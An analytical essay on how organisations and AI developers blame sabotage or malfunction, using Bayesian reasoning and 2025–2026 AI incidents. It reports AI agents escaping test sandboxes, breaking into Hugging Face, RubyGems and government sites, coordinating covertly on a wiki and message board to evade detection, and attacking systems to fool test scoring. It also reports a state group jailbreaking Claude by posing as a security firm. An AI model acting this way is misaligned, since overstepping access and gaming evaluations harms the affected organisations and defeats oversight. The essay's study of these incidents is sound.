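The attackers behind the Stuxnet worm designed it to make sabotage look like breakdowns. Stuxnet infected the systems that controlled the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. At long intervals it changed the centrifuges' speed enough to damage them, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. This type of centrifuge often broke anyway, so the operators had an ordinary explanation for each failure. American officials later told reporters that the planners had wanted the Iranians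 to blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

The operators seem not to have known that a worm was responsible until 2010, when a Belarusian antivirus company found it while examining a customer's computer in Iran. Researchers in several countries then worked out what it did. Even then, the Iranian government was slow to present itself as a victim. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

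### A Baltic cable that nobody sabotaged

People can also make the opposite mistake. On 26 January 2025 something damaged a data cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland. Several other Baltic cables had broken in the previous months. Many officials suspected Russia, and NATO had just begun extra patrols to protect the cables. Swedish prosecutors opened an investigation into aggravated sabotage and seized the *Vezhen*, a Bulgarian-owned cargo ship that had sailed from a Russian port.

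Eight days later they dropped the suspicion of sabotage and released the ship. The prosecutor, Mats Ljungqvist, said the *Vezhen* had broken the cable because of bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. The suspicion had been reasonable, given the earlier breaks. It ended quickly because the investigators could board the ship, look at the anchor and question the crew, and because they had no stake in the cable.

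### The arithmetic of a convenient claim

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much a motive should matter. Suppose 5% of failures of a certain kind are sabotage, so that of 1,000 such failures, 50 are attacks and 950 are accidents. An operator with a strong motive blames sabotage after 90% of the attacks and 30% of the accidents, so it makes 45 true claims and 285 false ones. Someone who hears the claim and knows nothing else should therefore put the probability of sabotage at 45 out of 330, or about 14%.

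The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Here it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. To use it, one starts with the odds before the claim, which are 1 to 19 at a probability of 5%, and multiplies by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The result is 3 to 19, which is again about 14%.

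Suppose a second operator, with less to gain, would blame sabotage after only 5% of accidents. Its likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds of sabotage become 18 to 19, a probability of about 49%. The same announcement should therefore count for much more from the second operator than from the first. The second operator's claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true, because accidents are much more common than attacks.

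Next, an independent laboratory examines the first operator's wreckage and finds something that is 20 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. The two ratios multiply to 60, so the odds are 60 to 19 and the probability is about 76%. Without the operator's public statement, the same finding would give odds of 20 to 19, or about 51%. The claim can therefore raise the probability from 51% to 76% even though the operator blames sabotage after almost a third of its accidents, and anyone who dismissed the claim because of the operator's motive would lose that information.

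The ratios multiply like this only if the finding doesn't depend on the operator. If the operator chose which samples to send, or told the laboratory what to look for, its motive could affect the finding too. If this reduced the laboratory's ratio from 20 to 2, the odds would be 6 to 19, and the probability would be 24%.

The 76% also covers every kind of saboteur, not only foreign agents. The commission made this point about Black Tom in 1930, when it wrote that "all incendiaries are not German agents" (quoted by Pika and colleagues). Suppose that, if there was sabotage, there is a 60% chance that the saboteur worked for a foreign state. The probability of a foreign attack is then 60% of 76%, or about 46%. A government could therefore have good evidence of arson and still probably be wrong to blame a foreign state.

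### What to ask about a sabotage story

Anyone judging a real claim has to estimate these ratios without 1,000 similar failures to count. It helps to ask whether the operator would have claimed sabotage even if there had been none. What it said after earlier failures and what it stands to gain this time are both good guides. By 1924 the railroad could win millions of dollars only if Germany had attacked Black Tom, so it would probably have filed its claim whatever it privately believed. The filing alone therefore gave the commission almost no evidence of sabotage. A claim that costs the operator money, perhaps because its insurance doesn't cover acts of war, deserves more weight.

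It also matters whether the physical or digital evidence comes from someone other than the party claiming sabotage. Outsiders found and analyzed Stuxnet, and international inspectors recorded that Iran was removing large numbers of centrifuges, so none of them had to trust Iran's government. In the Black Tom case, the railroad's own detectives wrote the reports on Kristoff, and the commission noticed that the selection it received left out much that seemed important. The reports weren't necessarily false, but the missing ones might have pointed the other way.

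A claim of sabotage made before an inquiry can't be based on the inquiry's findings. The FCC announced an attack on its comment system on the day of the failure, citing an analysis that nobody had done. An early claim may still be right, for example if a guard saw the intruder. But unless the operator can name such a source, the claim is a guess by someone with an interest in the answer. The same applies to early claims that a failure was an accident. The Jersey City police were no better informed on the day after the explosion than the FCC was on the day of its failure.

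Finally, a good sabotage claim has implications that others can check. If the Stuxnet worm was built to attack Natanz, its code should fit the equipment there, and it did. Part of the code dealt with groups of 164 devices, the number of centrifuges that Natanz linked together. That match would be very unlikely if the worm had nothing to do with the plant. Union Carbide's claim about Bhopal was harder to check because the company did not publicly name the worker it accused.

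But a forger can also produce a good match, which is why the lemon-juice message troubled Roberts. Suppose there was a 10% chance that such a message would turn up if Germany was guilty, and a 2% chance that somebody would forge one if Germany was innocent. The likelihood ratio is then only 5, however conclusive a genuine message would be. Raising the ratio requires evidence against forgery, such as tests of the paper or a record of who had owned the magazine. Much of the American commissioner's 1939 opinion is therefore about where the message had come from.

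### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The starting figure of 5% is the weakest part of the calculation. Historians disagree about how much sabotage German agents committed in the United States during the First World War. *German Spies Detonated 2 Million Pounds of Explosives* (2025) reports more than 50 acts between 1914 and 1918. Pika and colleagues cite a history that attributes almost 200 explosions to Germany before April 1917. Whoever made these counts had to decide which doubtful explosions to include, so the base rate partly depends on the same judgements it is supposed to inform.

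If there were 1,000 fires and explosions at munitions sites in all (another invented number), the two counts would give starting probabilities of about 5% and 20%. The table shows how much the starting probability matters. It also includes 1%, which might suit an ordinary factory in peacetime.

| Probability of sabotage before any evidence | After a claim by the operator with a strong motive (ratio 3) | After a claim by the operator with less to gain (ratio 18) | After the first operator's claim and the independent finding (ratio 60) |
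|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% | 38% |
| 5% | 14% | 49% | 76% |
| 20% | 43% | 82% | 94% |

Two reasonable people could therefore hear the same claim, agree about the operator's motive and still put the probability of sabotage at 14% and 43%. They would do better to look for more evidence than to argue about the starting figure. Independent evidence supporting the claim would raise their estimates to 76% and 94%, so both would think sabotage was likely.

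An operator's silence is also hard to interpret. If the first operator says nothing about sabotage after a failure, the probability of sabotage falls from 5% to below 1%, because this operator would usually have claimed it after a real attack. But victims who don't know they are under attack can't report it. Suppose operators like those at Natanz would blame sabotage after only 10% of attacks and 5% of accidents. Their silence would then lower the probability only from 5% to about 4.7%.

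Attackers can also exploit distrust. If a company is known for blaming saboteurs for its own mistakes, an enemy can attack it and expect nobody to believe its claim of sabotage. Black Tom's careless owners similarly made it a good target, because it was easy to enter and investigators had someone else to blame. If attackers do choose targets this way, a distrusted operator faces more real attacks than others, and the starting probability of sabotage should be higher for it. In the table, raising that probability from 5% to 20% would more than cancel the effect of lowering the ratio from the trusted operator's 18 to, say, 4.

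Even an attacker's confession isn't decisive. A German agent could falsely claim to have sabotaged Black Tom to impress his friends or his paymasters, and the commission at first thought one had. A state may likewise want credit for an accident that makes its enemy look vulnerable.

An operator that fears a real attack can protect itself by arranging in advance for outsiders to keep copies of its records. In the earlier model, this raises the chance of exposure (p) and makes false stories less attractive. If the operator would then blame sabotage after only 5% of accidents instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio of its claim rises from 3 to 18, and people have much more reason to believe it when it really is attacked.

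## What AI developers have said when their own systems failed

When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually holds the logs, as the FCC did, and is often the only one who knows how it trained and instructed the system. So outsiders can't easily check the developer's first explanation. In 2025 and 2026, developers blamed outside attackers, an unnamed insider, faulty code or settings and, increasingly, their own models.

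| What happened | When | When the explanation became public | Who found the cause | What the developer blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's services became unreliable | January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Attackers from outside |
| xAI's chatbot Grok kept raising South African politics | 14 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 | xAI | An unauthorised change by an unnamed person |
| Grok praised Hitler | 8 July 2025 | 12 July 2025 | xAI | A code update |
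| A Claude model entered outside systems during a test | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic, on a second look | The model, stuck on a task it had spoiled |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | A configuration error |
| OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems | May 2026 | 11 September 2026 | Nightingale Collective | Its agents, doing "benign tasks" |
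| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | May and June 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | Its agents |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer 2026 | 25 September 2026 | Transluce | Its agents, mostly doing "routine research tasks" |
| OpenAI's agents entered Australian government sites | June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI knew by August | Its agents |
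| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI | Its models |

### DeepSeek's attackers

On 27 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Its app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, so a surge in new users could have caused much of the trouble.

DeepSeek's claim of an attack was probably true, because some independent evidence supported it. XLab, a laboratory of the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, monitors the commands that criminals send to networks of hijacked machines, which it can do without DeepSeek's logs. It reported attacks on DeepSeek during January and saw two of these networks join in on 30 January. But both joined after DeepSeek's announcement, and only DeepSeek could say how much of the trouble on 27 January came from attackers.

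DeepSeek didn't accuse any country. Chinese state media reported that attacks had come from IP addresses in the United States, but a machine's location doesn't show who controls it.

That same week, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The attacks may excuse the unreliable service, but they are unrelated to the open database.

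### xAI's unnamed insider

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions, against company policy. xAI promised to publish those instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

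xAI didn't name the person or allege any hostile purpose, so this was closer to an accusation of misconduct than to a sabotage story. It had the same weakness as Union Carbide's account of Bhopal, because an unnamed worker can't dispute the charge. The promised reforms also amounted to an admission that one person had been able to change what Grok told millions of people. Three months earlier, an xAI co-founder had blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On Coombs's theory, the second such explanation should have earned xAI less sympathy than the first.

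In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update and stressed that the fault was separate from the underlying language model. This explanation protected xAI's main product. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were blaming their own models.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) attributes the intrusions to a configuration error that gave the models internet access during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency dates the earliest intrusion to April.

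An organisation that blames a configuration error is admitting that its own people, or a contractor, set something up badly. Coombs would put that in his preventable cluster, where the public assigns the most blame. But the error explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they then broke into other people's computers.

The review also missed a case. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a hacking exercise in another organisation's test environment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026), the model accidentally made its task impossible, had no way to quit and started looking for other routes to its target, gaining unauthorised access to real systems in the process. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, about eight months later. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three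 separate US government websites* mentions that Meta and Google have also reported agents going rogue.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to support this, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) admitted that the company didn't know which model the agents used. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or downloaded an unrestricted one. It named no country, apologised for the disruption and listed the weaknesses it had fixed.

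Hugging Face was right about the intrusion and about the agents. Its mistake was to assume that a hostile person had sent them.

At that point OpenAI seems to have thought it might be a victim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. The company then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own system on 20 July and told the public the next day.

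In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had driven the incident, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". It had been testing how well they could exploit software weaknesses, inside an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI accepted responsibility promptly and didn't suggest that an adversary had steered the models. It did say that the models had got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software, which is the closest thing to blaming a partner in any of the ten cases. The announcement's title was also generous to OpenAI, because it presented OpenAI and the company its models had broken into as partners addressing a security incident.

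It is hard to say how much credit OpenAI deserves for owning up. Hugging Face had detailed records, outside forensic specialists and an open police report, so the chance of exposure (p in the earlier model) was high. An admission under those conditions doesn't show what a developer would do if nobody else had the evidence.

OpenAI was slower to disclose what its staff had known beforehand. Its technical report of 26 August revealed that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July other responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning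 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded only that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their written reasoning, and more than a million entries from an improvised message board.

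*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

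The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already found a way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The effort was pointless because the company's version of the scoring didn't include the check they were trying to beat, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

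Nobody asked the investigators whether an outsider had steered the agents, but they did examine the agents' instructions. All or nearly all of the agents had started with a task from the test, with instructions to use only the intended method. They later took assignments from one another. Together with the transcripts, this is good evidence that no foreign power directed the attack, and far better than anyone outside Venezuela's government had about the Guri dam.

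The inquiry had serious limits, most of which the investigators described themselves:

- OpenAI set the dates they could cover. How well its safeguards had worked and how it had handled the incident were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important without a note saying so, apart from exceptions they marked.
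- They couldn't run the main model to see whether it would behave the same way again.
- Agents had tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it.

In the last of these cases, one of the two models involved in the attack also did much of the work of investigating it. The investigators said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples of its work by hand and found errors but no sign of deliberate deception.

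METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs more access than this. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Sandia's engineers had comparable freedom in the *Iowa* investigation because they could test the suspect powder themselves. The three researchers still had much better access than the Spanish officers in their small boat, and they used it to change the official story about the agents' motive.

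### Does "the AI went rogue" shift the blame?

The day after OpenAI's admission, some critics said the company had found a new scapegoat in its AI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an AI acting on its own treats software as a person and makes OpenAI look less responsible than it was. He pointed out that people had chosen to turn off the safeguards, and he thought the system had followed the instructions in its prompt.

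Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, disagreed about the AI's autonomy. He said that, as far as anybody could tell, the AI "did this hack all by itself" and its makers had not chosen Hugging Face as a target.

The later evidence supports Shea-Blymyer on this point. The instructions had limited the agents to one method, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised before they carried on. It is hard to describe that as following the prompt. Cools was speaking before this evidence came out, and OpenAI had already said that the test asked its models to use complex attack paths, so his reading was reasonable at the time. (Forlini notes that OpenAI's August report still left out the exact prompt.)

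But Cools was right about the safeguards, and he could have added several other human decisions. People at OpenAI gave the agents access to a service with a route to the internet, let the run continue after the alert of 27 June and restarted the tests in July. They also chose a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and gave some agents very large budgets to keep trying. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

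OpenAI also chose how to train its models, and it found that this training had rewarded some of the cheating and probing that later led to the intrusion. A company that says its model went rogue may be describing a tendency that it produced itself. The company can be responsible even if the agents acted autonomously. The agents' decision to attack Hugging Face triggered the intrusion, and the reduced safeguards, missed alerts and training helped make it possible.

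Blaming the model therefore helps a developer less than blaming a saboteur, because a saboteur is an outsider and the model belongs to the company, as Exxon's captain did. It may still help a little, because in Coombs's terms it makes the failure look like an accident with a difficult technology instead of a mistake by managers. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the whole world and predicted that other developers' models would soon be as capable. That prediction may well be true, but it also makes the failure look like the whole industry's problem. A developer that describes its model as unprecedented at hacking also advertises the model's capability, whether it means to or not, while a chemical company gets no such benefit from describing a leak.

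### Incidents that outsiders traced to OpenAI

After July, outsiders found many of the new cases. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with malicious packages, and it had to suspend new registrations for several days. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld, a member of its security team, wrote that it was dealing with "a major malicious attack". People who later examined the packages were puzzled because many of them had just fetched public documents from British local councils.

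On 11 September the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, reported that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In a confirmation quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems to get online "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This is an example of what Benoit calls reducing offensiveness. The agents had also tried to steal users' access keys, and volunteers had to work for hours to contain them, even if the tasks were benign.

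For four months, then, the people who ran RubyGems were honestly mistaken about what had happened to them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible reasons why OpenAI hadn't corrected them, and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) supports the first reason, citing two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's staff learned about the attack from the Nightingale Collective. It also reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found signs of agents testing Hugging Face's defences on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed an event on that date, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what it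 had described.

OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, where they swapped advice on their tasks and on avoiding restrictions. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August and published their findings on 4 September. Nairametrics, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials had known about the edits for weeks and kept quiet. Other investigators then found similar messages on more than ten other websites. When journalists asked about these sites, OpenAI didn't explain its silence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. It said it was conducting a broad review and had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

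The Australian case also took months to come out. On 23 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. News reports described this as a breach of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement the same day. It told CNN that the event had happened in June but that the company had learned of it only in August. Outside researchers who published on the day of the announcement had seen only a minor and apparently unsuccessful attempt on an Australian health statistics site. They thought this probably overlapped with what Albanese described, so the public record doesn't make clear how far the agents got.

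Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that agents had also probed US government websites. They failed to get into an Education Department site, but retrieved public data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had not been "as fast as we would have liked", and said it was trying to balance transparency with getting a clear understanding first.

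Altman's explanation deserves some weight. The FCC announced an attack on the day of its failure, before analysing anything, and a developer that waits for the facts is less likely to repeat that mistake. But OpenAI could have told the owner of a wiki that the strange edits came from its agents, even if it didn't know why the agents had made them. By keeping quiet, OpenAI also avoided any statement that the researchers could disprove.

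### Naming the developer

Outsiders who attribute an attack to a developer face the same problem as the commission that examined the lemon-juice message, since somebody could have planted the clues. Hundreds of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their name or their author's name, but anybody could have put it there. The Nightingale Collective had better evidence in the files that the agents sought. The RubyGems agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki, by the same methods, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. A forger working in May would have had to imitate activity that nobody had yet noticed on an obscure wiki. OpenAI then confirmed the attribution, which settled the matter because a company has little reason to confess falsely to an attack.

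Some other clues are weaker. Investigators traced some of the messages on other sites to addresses in Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses that service, but so do many other companies.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has been careful about attribution. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues described three attempted intrusions between May and June. They linked two to OpenAI's known agents by their targets, tactics and timing. They did not link the third, an attempt on a library at the University of New Mexico, to those agents, although it happened in the same weeks.

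A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada by someone looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers wrote, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) summarised the findings as pointing to Google's agents as well as OpenAI's. The researchers linked Google to the activity on the Education Department's site because the agents there seemed to be answering a question from a test that Google had published, but any developer can use a published test. More than 10,000 of the requests to that site carried a tag beginning with "oai".

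Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of cases, had entries up to 14 October 2026. Two of the October entries are labelled "Model and operator unknown". Another describes named models, including MiniMax and GLM from China and xAI's Grok, trying to get round website restrictions during public tests. But the developer of a model is often not the one running it. Hugging Face, for example, used a freely available GLM model to analyse the attack on its own systems, and the operator of an intruding agent that runs on GLM could likewise be in any country.

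People can also mistake an agent for a human. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* describes a student who spotted an attempt to tamper with shared software and argued with the person he thought was behind it. Britain's AI Security Institute later identified his opponent as an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in a test that Anthropic called "deliberately permissive".

### No false accusation against a foreign state, so far

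There is no public evidence that any AI developer falsely blamed a foreign state for a failure of its own system between January 2025 and mid-October 2026. DeepSeek blamed attackers but named no country, and its claim was probably true. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their own models and settings, even though a foreign attack on an American AI laboratory would have been easy to believe.

However, ten cases can't show that such accusations are rare. If developers falsely blamed a foreign state after 26% of their failures, ten cases picked at random would still include no false accusation about 5% of the time. These ten also aren't independent, because five involve OpenAI.

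The cases in the table are not a random sample. If a developer falsely blamed a foreign attack and everyone believed it, the incident would be on record as an attack, and the table could not list the claim as false. Outsiders can find agents only where they leave public traces, such as wiki edits or entries in a web archive. An agent that damages its developer's own network leaves no such traces, so a developer could most easily invent an intruder there. Investigators also search for signs they already know, including the letters "oai", so they will tend to find more of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse than developers that have searched less thoroughly or published less.

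The public took four months to learn who had flooded RubyGems, and Anthropic took about eight to disclose the intrusion of January 2026. So a false story that a developer told in the late summer of 2026 could easily have gone undetected until October.

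## Would AI developers or agencies blame a foreign attack?

A developer whose AI system has done serious harm could say that a foreign state was behind it. The argument that some developer will eventually say this falsely has five premises:

1. Admitting that its own system failed costs a developer a lot.
2. Blaming an attack costs it less.
3. Foreign attacks are plausible enough for people to believe the story.
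4. Exposure is unlikely, or comes too late to matter.
5. The people who decide what to say would act on these incentives.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI, so it rests on an analogy with mines, chemical plants, warships and websites. The closest published argument is about blaming the AI itself. Fortune (2026) calls it convenient for AI companies when people say that agents "escape" or go rogue, because the public then holds humans less responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports a similar warning from ethicists. But the model is the company's own product, so a foreign state would be a better scapegoat if people believed the accusation.

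The premises also have to hold in the same case. This is difficult because the failures that are most damaging to admit usually hurt outsiders, who then have their own evidence.

### The price of admitting a malfunction

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face shows that the first premise is at least partly true. Within about a week, politicians from both US parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which according to the Los Angeles Times would make AI companies create a single point for shutting down their systems. If OpenAI had persuaded everyone that foreign hackers had steered its agents, Congress might have talked about the hackers instead.

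However, the bill would bind every AI company, so OpenAI's rivals would share the burden. Some of the alarm also came from the event itself, which Hugging Face had already made public.

Developers can also choose which of several failures to admit. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described its models' intrusions as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs it), partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on such incidents, observes that Anthropic changed its account of the cause but not of who was responsible.

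Anthropic probably believed its first account. Still, for a company that sells models, a badly run test is much less damaging than a model that breaks into other people's computers. A developer that wants to reduce the blame can therefore admit to the less damaging failure, which is safer than inventing an attacker.

### Attack and malfunction in the rules

The US guidance of 16 October 2026 seems to give a developer a reason to blame an attack. The agencies don't count an event as a control incident if an adversary directed the agent, for example through a prompt injection. A footnote to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) adds a second example, an "intentionally backdoored" model, which somebody has secretly prepared to misbehave, usually in response to a hidden signal. A developer that blames either of these is saying that it had no control incident.

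A developer gains little by blaming a foreign attack. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to report a control incident can leave it unreported. A foreign attack is a cybersecurity incident. The agencies call an event a control incident if the AI system is its source and a cybersecurity incident if a system or its information is the target, so one event can be both. A developer that reports a foreign attack will have to deal with CISA and the police, who may ask harder questions than a standards institute would.

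The definition also does not settle mixed cases. Suppose a hacker plants an instruction telling an agent to copy one file, and the agent copies it and then breaks into three other companies to find more. On a natural reading, the agent was instructed to copy the file but not to break into the companies. The developer could accurately report an attack, but would be wrong to say that it explained everything the agent did.

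Binding laws leave less room for choosing a label:

| Law | When an attack is reportable | When a malfunction is reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, causing death or injury | Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably similar | Probably similar | 72 hours |
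| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The incident has serious consequences, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | Without undue delay |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the categories of incident that developers must report in California, which also include harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's law defines catastrophic risk the same way. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer there has less time to settle on an explanation. In Europe, whether a developer must report an incident depends on its consequences,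 so blaming a false culprit would not remove the duty.

These laws therefore remove most of the gain from calling a malfunction an attack, but two gaps remain in California. The first is that a planted instruction doesn't involve the model's weights, so it falls outside the reporting category for attacks. A lawyer might then argue that a hijacked agent isn't a "loss of control" either, since somebody was controlling it. A regulator would probably reply that the developer has lost control of an agent that follows an outsider's instructions. The second gap concerns models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring. California makes some of these cases reportable even if nobody gets hurt, while an attack on the weights is reportable only if somebody does. A developer facing such a case could avoid reporting it by blaming an intruder.

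A developer that falsely blamed a foreign attack would be taking a legal risk in California. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, SB 53 forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would not punish an honest misattribution. In New York, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to IRMI. A developer could provide all of this truthfully without naming a culprit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the New York law, and victims can't sue under it.

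*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes rules that would close both gaps. Developers would have to argue in advance, claim by claim, that their system was safe, and any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet and one did, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours, whether a spy or a bug had let the agent out. A government agency would then have the power to investigate the cause.

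### Liability and insurance

A sabotage claim may help more in court, but blaming an attacker generally fails if the company should have foreseen the attack. Planted instructions are now so well known that federal agencies use them as an example in official guidance. A developer would find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

*When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, a lawyer's article in In Business, argues that an AI system's autonomy may complicate arguments about causation and foreseeability but does not excuse anyone from taking reasonable care. If this is right, the victims' lawyers will ask the same questions after an attack as after a malfunction, such as who gave the agent access to the hospital's computers and why nobody noticed for six hours. An attack would help the developer's defence most if it was new and skilful enough to beat a careful company, which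 is another reason to expect companies to describe their attackers as highly sophisticated.

Insurance gives a company a reason to blame criminals instead of a state. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. They refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts and Western governments had blamed the Russian military. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, largely because the exclusion was about traditional warfare, and the parties later settled. In 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring new cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

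The company's own announcement doesn't settle whether such an exclusion applies. Some of the new clauses give most weight to whether the government of the affected country has blamed another state. But a company that has publicly accused China or Russia has already made the claim its insurer would rely on, and it will look dishonest if it then tells a court that the attackers might have been ordinary thieves.

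The new US definitions could have the opposite effect. The National Law Review expects "control incident" to appear in insurance questionnaires. If insurers charge more to companies with many control incidents, companies will want to classify doubtful cases as attacks. Together, the two effects favor blaming an attack without saying where it came from. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, and its claim was probably true. The second premise is therefore stronger for vague claims of an attack than for claims that name a foreign state.

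### Would people believe it?

At least one foreign state has apparently used a commercial AI agent to attack computer systems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to work for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. According to the State of AI Report, which seems to describe the same campaign, the model carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The attackers got round its safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive work. The model made things up, which limited the damage, and only some of the intrusions succeeded.

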